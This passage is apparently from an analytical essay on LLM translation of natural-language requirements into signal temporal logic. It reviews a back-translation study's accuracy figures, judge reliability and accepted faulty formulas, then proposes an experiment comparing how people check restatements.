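| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 20 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 25 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 38 of 40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 37 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 39 of 40 |

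In the 500-requirement test, an automated judge compared each restatement with the requirement, and a simulated user wrote the corrections. For the 43 incomplete requirements, a complete version written by an expert stood in for the user's intent. The judge and the simulated user received this version, but the translator did not.

Ye and Yin call both percentages accuracy, but the first is the share of formulas with the intended meaning, and the second is the share of requirements for which the judge accepted some formula, right or wrong.

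The smallest model hardly improved, although it received more than eight corrections per requirement on average. It kept returning the same formula until the rounds ran out, despite repeated feedback that a fan had to run for 240 seconds, not forever. The 3B and 7B models gained about 30 percentage points. The four strongest gained between 10 and 18 points and needed fewer than one correction for every two requirements. Feedback therefore helps only if the translator can act on it, and even then not reliably. The 3B model corrected a misplaced time limit in a rule about parking in three rounds, but never corrected the same error in a very similar rule about route guidance.

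To test whether the corrections mattered or the model just needed more attempts, Ye and Yin replaced them with a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again. On a separate subset, this lowered the share of correct formulas from 44.0% to 17.5% for the 3B model and from 99.5% to 89.9% for Qwen3.8-Max. The lower figures are close to the models' first-attempt scores in the main test, so extra attempts alone seem to help very little.

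The strongest models may have gained mostly from receiving missing information rather than from restatements. Of the 500 requirements, 43 are incomplete, lacking information such as a threshold, so without lucky guesses a model can translate at most 457 (91.4%) correctly on the first attempt. Qwen3.7-Max got 445 right at first and eventually had 496 accepted, a gain of 51. Up to 43 of those could be incomplete requirements, for which the system asks a clarifying question much as ClarifySTL does. Ye and Yin do not break down the gain by type of requirement, so restatements may account for as few as eight of the 51. The 3B model gained 152, of which at least 109 must have been complete requirements.

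### What the judge let through

The judge was a panel of three language models that decided by majority vote, with simple rules settling the easiest cases. It agreed with experts on 398 of the 400 cases they had labelled, accepting 248 of 249 correct formulas and rejecting 150 of 151 wrong ones. The claim that back-translations agree with expert judgement in 99.5% of cases rests on this result, but the figure measures decisions to accept or reject, not the quality of the restatements. Single models that compared the requirement directly with the formula agreed with the experts in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases, but they worked on a different set of cases, and a panel of three may have an advantage over one model anyway.

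Experts also reviewed 634 formulas that the full system had accepted and confirmed 629 of them, or 99.2%. To test a less careful judge, Ye and Yin introduced a 10% rate of false acceptances. With the 3B model, the share of requirements that ended in acceptance rose to 83.0%, while the share with a correct formula fell from 44.0% to 37.0%. If a translator produces ten wrong formulas in a row, the probability that such a judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Qwen3.8-Max presented far fewer wrong formulas, and its share of requirements with a correct formula fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%.

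Two of the published sessions show how a faulty formula can get past even the careful judge. One requirement was that whenever a driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an emergency call, the hazard lights must start flashing within half a second. After seven rounds, the judge accepted

(*switch* → F<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> *flash*) ∧ (*call* → F<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> *flash*).

Earlier attempts had an "always" around the whole formula, but this one does not. Unless that is a misprint, the formula concerns only time 0 and doesn't guarantee any lights for a driver who presses the switch a minute later. Omitting "always" was the most common error when students wrote LTL, and the same error appeared here while the model was fixing something else.

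The other session concerned a drone that had to reach an altitude of 78 to 82 metres within 40 seconds and stay there for five minutes. With *band* for that range, the first formula was F<sub>[0,40]</sub>(*band* ∧ G<sub>[0,300]</sub> *band*), which seems reasonable. The judge rejected it and in the eighth round accepted

¬*band* U<sub>[0,40]</sub> (*band* ∧ G<sub>[0,300]</sub> *band*).

According to the restatement, the drone stays outside the band until it enters and then remains inside for 300 seconds, which sounds right. But under Ye and Yin's rule for "until", as with "lab until corridor", the drone would have to be both outside and inside the band at the moment of entry, so no trace satisfies the formula. A satisfiability test would have exposed this contradiction immediately, whereas a user could read the English sentence many times without suspecting it. Under the more usual definition,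 the formula can be satisfied, but it forbids the drone from overshooting the band and then settling in it within the 40 seconds, which the rejected formula allowed.

### When people did the checking

In the test with people, participants supplied 40 requirements and worked through each with all seven models, for a total of 280 sessions. They accepted a formula in 202 sessions (72.1%). Ye and Yin do not report how many people took part or how much they knew about STL, and they had no expert check the accepted formulas. The perfect score for Qwen3.8-27B therefore shows that participants accepted a formula for all 40 requirements, but not that those formulas were correct.

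The rejections show that participants clearly weren't approving whatever they saw. In the sessions with the smallest model, they sent 40 requests and 297 corrections, so the system made 337 attempts at a formula. Participants accepted three, which is fewer than 1% of the attempts even if all three were wrong. With the 3B model they accepted 20 of 40, or 50%. Judging by the noise test, that figure would have been nearer 83% if they had accepted one wrong formula in ten.

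That is encouraging, but small models make obvious mistakes. The restatement about the fan, for example, listed the same condition twice. Seeing several models' versions of one requirement would also have made the bad ones easier to recognise. A strong model's subtler faults are harder for a user to notice. If 11% of first formulas are wrong and the user accepts half of those, at least 5.5% of the final formulas will be wrong, compared with under 2% if the automated judge's record holds.

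### Two less favourable results

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a language model's back-translation scores barely separated right STL formulas from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.634). Ye and Yin's accept-or-reject decisions, treated as scores, have an AUROC of 0.995 (the average of 150/151 and 248/249). The test cases probably explain much of the difference. Ye and Yin's experts reviewed one another's annotations and settled disagreements, whereas the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used contains conflicting reference formulas.

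Unlike Wang and colleagues' judge, a real user knows which reading they meant, so the judge's low score is weaker evidence against asking users than against asking models. But the judge scored about the same with a back-translation as when it read the formula directly (0.634 against 0.630), which casts some doubt on how much the back-translation helps.

English text did not significantly improve people's accuracy in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag study, so it is not obvious why it should help Ye and Yin's users.

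### Restating and foreseeing

The results probably differ because the two groups were answering different questions. Someone who confirms a restatement compares two descriptions of a task. The capture-the-flag participants had to foresee every plan that a description allows, and translating the description into English doesn't identify those plans.

The faulty specification from that game, F<sub>[0,20]</sub> *flag* ∧ F<sub>[0,30]</sub> *home* ∧ G<sub>[0,30]</sub> *clear*, shows how a user can confirm an accurate restatement and still miss the fault. Suppose a user asks the robot to reach the flag within 20 steps, be home within 30 and stay clear of opponents. An accurate restatement would be "The robot is at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, is at home at some point in the first 30, and is clear of opponents throughout." The user would probably accept this at once, since it repeats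 the request almost word for word. But a robot that starts at home has already met the second condition, so the formula allows it to go to the flag and stay there.

The same comparison works for the other faults:

| Fault | Restatement | Difference from the request |
|---|---|---|
| The blind may open again | It is closed at some point | "At some point" replaces "remain" |
| The tray may be empty | The robot is in the lab and, then or later, in the ward | The sample is missing |
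| The robot may stay at the flag | It is at the flag at some point and at home at some point | None |
| The robot may not finish crossing when cleaning starts | It is never in the corridor during cleaning | None |

The evidence fits this explanation. People rejected nearly all the bad restatements from the smallest model, whereas the capture-the-flag players misjudged most of the specifications that allowed a loss. But the studies also differed in other ways, and no experiment has yet changed only the question. Ye and Yin's participants supplied their own requirements, while the players received a goal from the researchers. The errors were probably more obvious in the first study, and many of the formulas may have been simpler.

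Restatement helps even less with wishes that nobody has expressed. Ye and Yin hope that people will correct their omissions when they see the consequences, but a restatement only repeats the rule, so readers have to work out the consequences themselves. A missing threshold is noticeable because the formula is incomplete without a number. The rule G(cleaning → ¬corridor) has no such gap, so neither a clarifying question nor a restatement would draw attention to the case where the robot is already halfway along the corridor when cleaning starts. The 500-requirement test could not have measured this kind of failure, because the intent in every case was a sentence that an expert had already written.

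The user would probably object, though, if the sentence described a consequence of the formula, such as "If cleaning starts while the robot is in the corridor, it has already broken the rule." In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) argue that people often find it easier to judge one run than a whole specification, and that inspecting formula fragments, as in nl2spec, can be as hard as writing them. Their tool, ARTEMIS, splits a request into phrases and asks the user to confirm that nothing has been lost or invented. It then shows short runs on which two readings of a phrase differ.

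One of their phrases, "exceeding sensor limits", could become "upon limit" or "whenever limit" in NASA's structured English. If the reading stays over the limit for three steps, "upon" triggers a response once and "whenever" triggers it at each step, though most people would take the two to mean the same. A user shown that run can choose between them without knowing the rule for either word. *LLMon*, the tool described in *The Power of Reframing Using LLMs in Synthesizing RV Monitors*, also looks for distinguishing runs and produces verbal descriptions as well.

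A description of such a trace in words might be easy to read and still show the user a consequence of the formula. But if every translation of the hospital request forbids the corridor during cleaning, nothing prompts the software to mention the robot that is already inside.

### Changing only the question

A decisive study would give people the same restatements but ask them different questions. Participants would write tasks for a robot whose surroundings they know, such as a delivery robot on their own ward. A language model would translate the tasks into formulas, and researchers would add known faults to some of them. Some faults would be visible in the restatement, such as "at some point" in place of "throughout". With others, the restatement would still read like the original request, but the formula would allow an unwanted run or forbid an acceptable one.

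One group would read each restatement and say whether it matched the request. A second would read the same restatement and say whether the robot could follow it and still do something unacceptable, or break it while doing something acceptable. A third would also read a description of one run that software had chosen as a likely point of disagreement. Everyone would then judge animated runs of their own tasks, so that the researchers could compare each formula with what that person wanted. The animations would have to come last because they might reveal the faults.

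If the explanation is right, the first group should catch most of the visible faults and few of the hidden ones, and the second should do only a little better on the hidden ones. The third group would show whether people catch hidden faults as often as visible ones when a consequence is described to them. To detect a fall in wrong acceptances from 40% to 20% with 80% power, the researchers would need about 80 faulty formulas of each kind in each group, and more if each person judged several. They would also need enough correct formulas to identify people who reject everything, and experts to check every formula that participants accepted.
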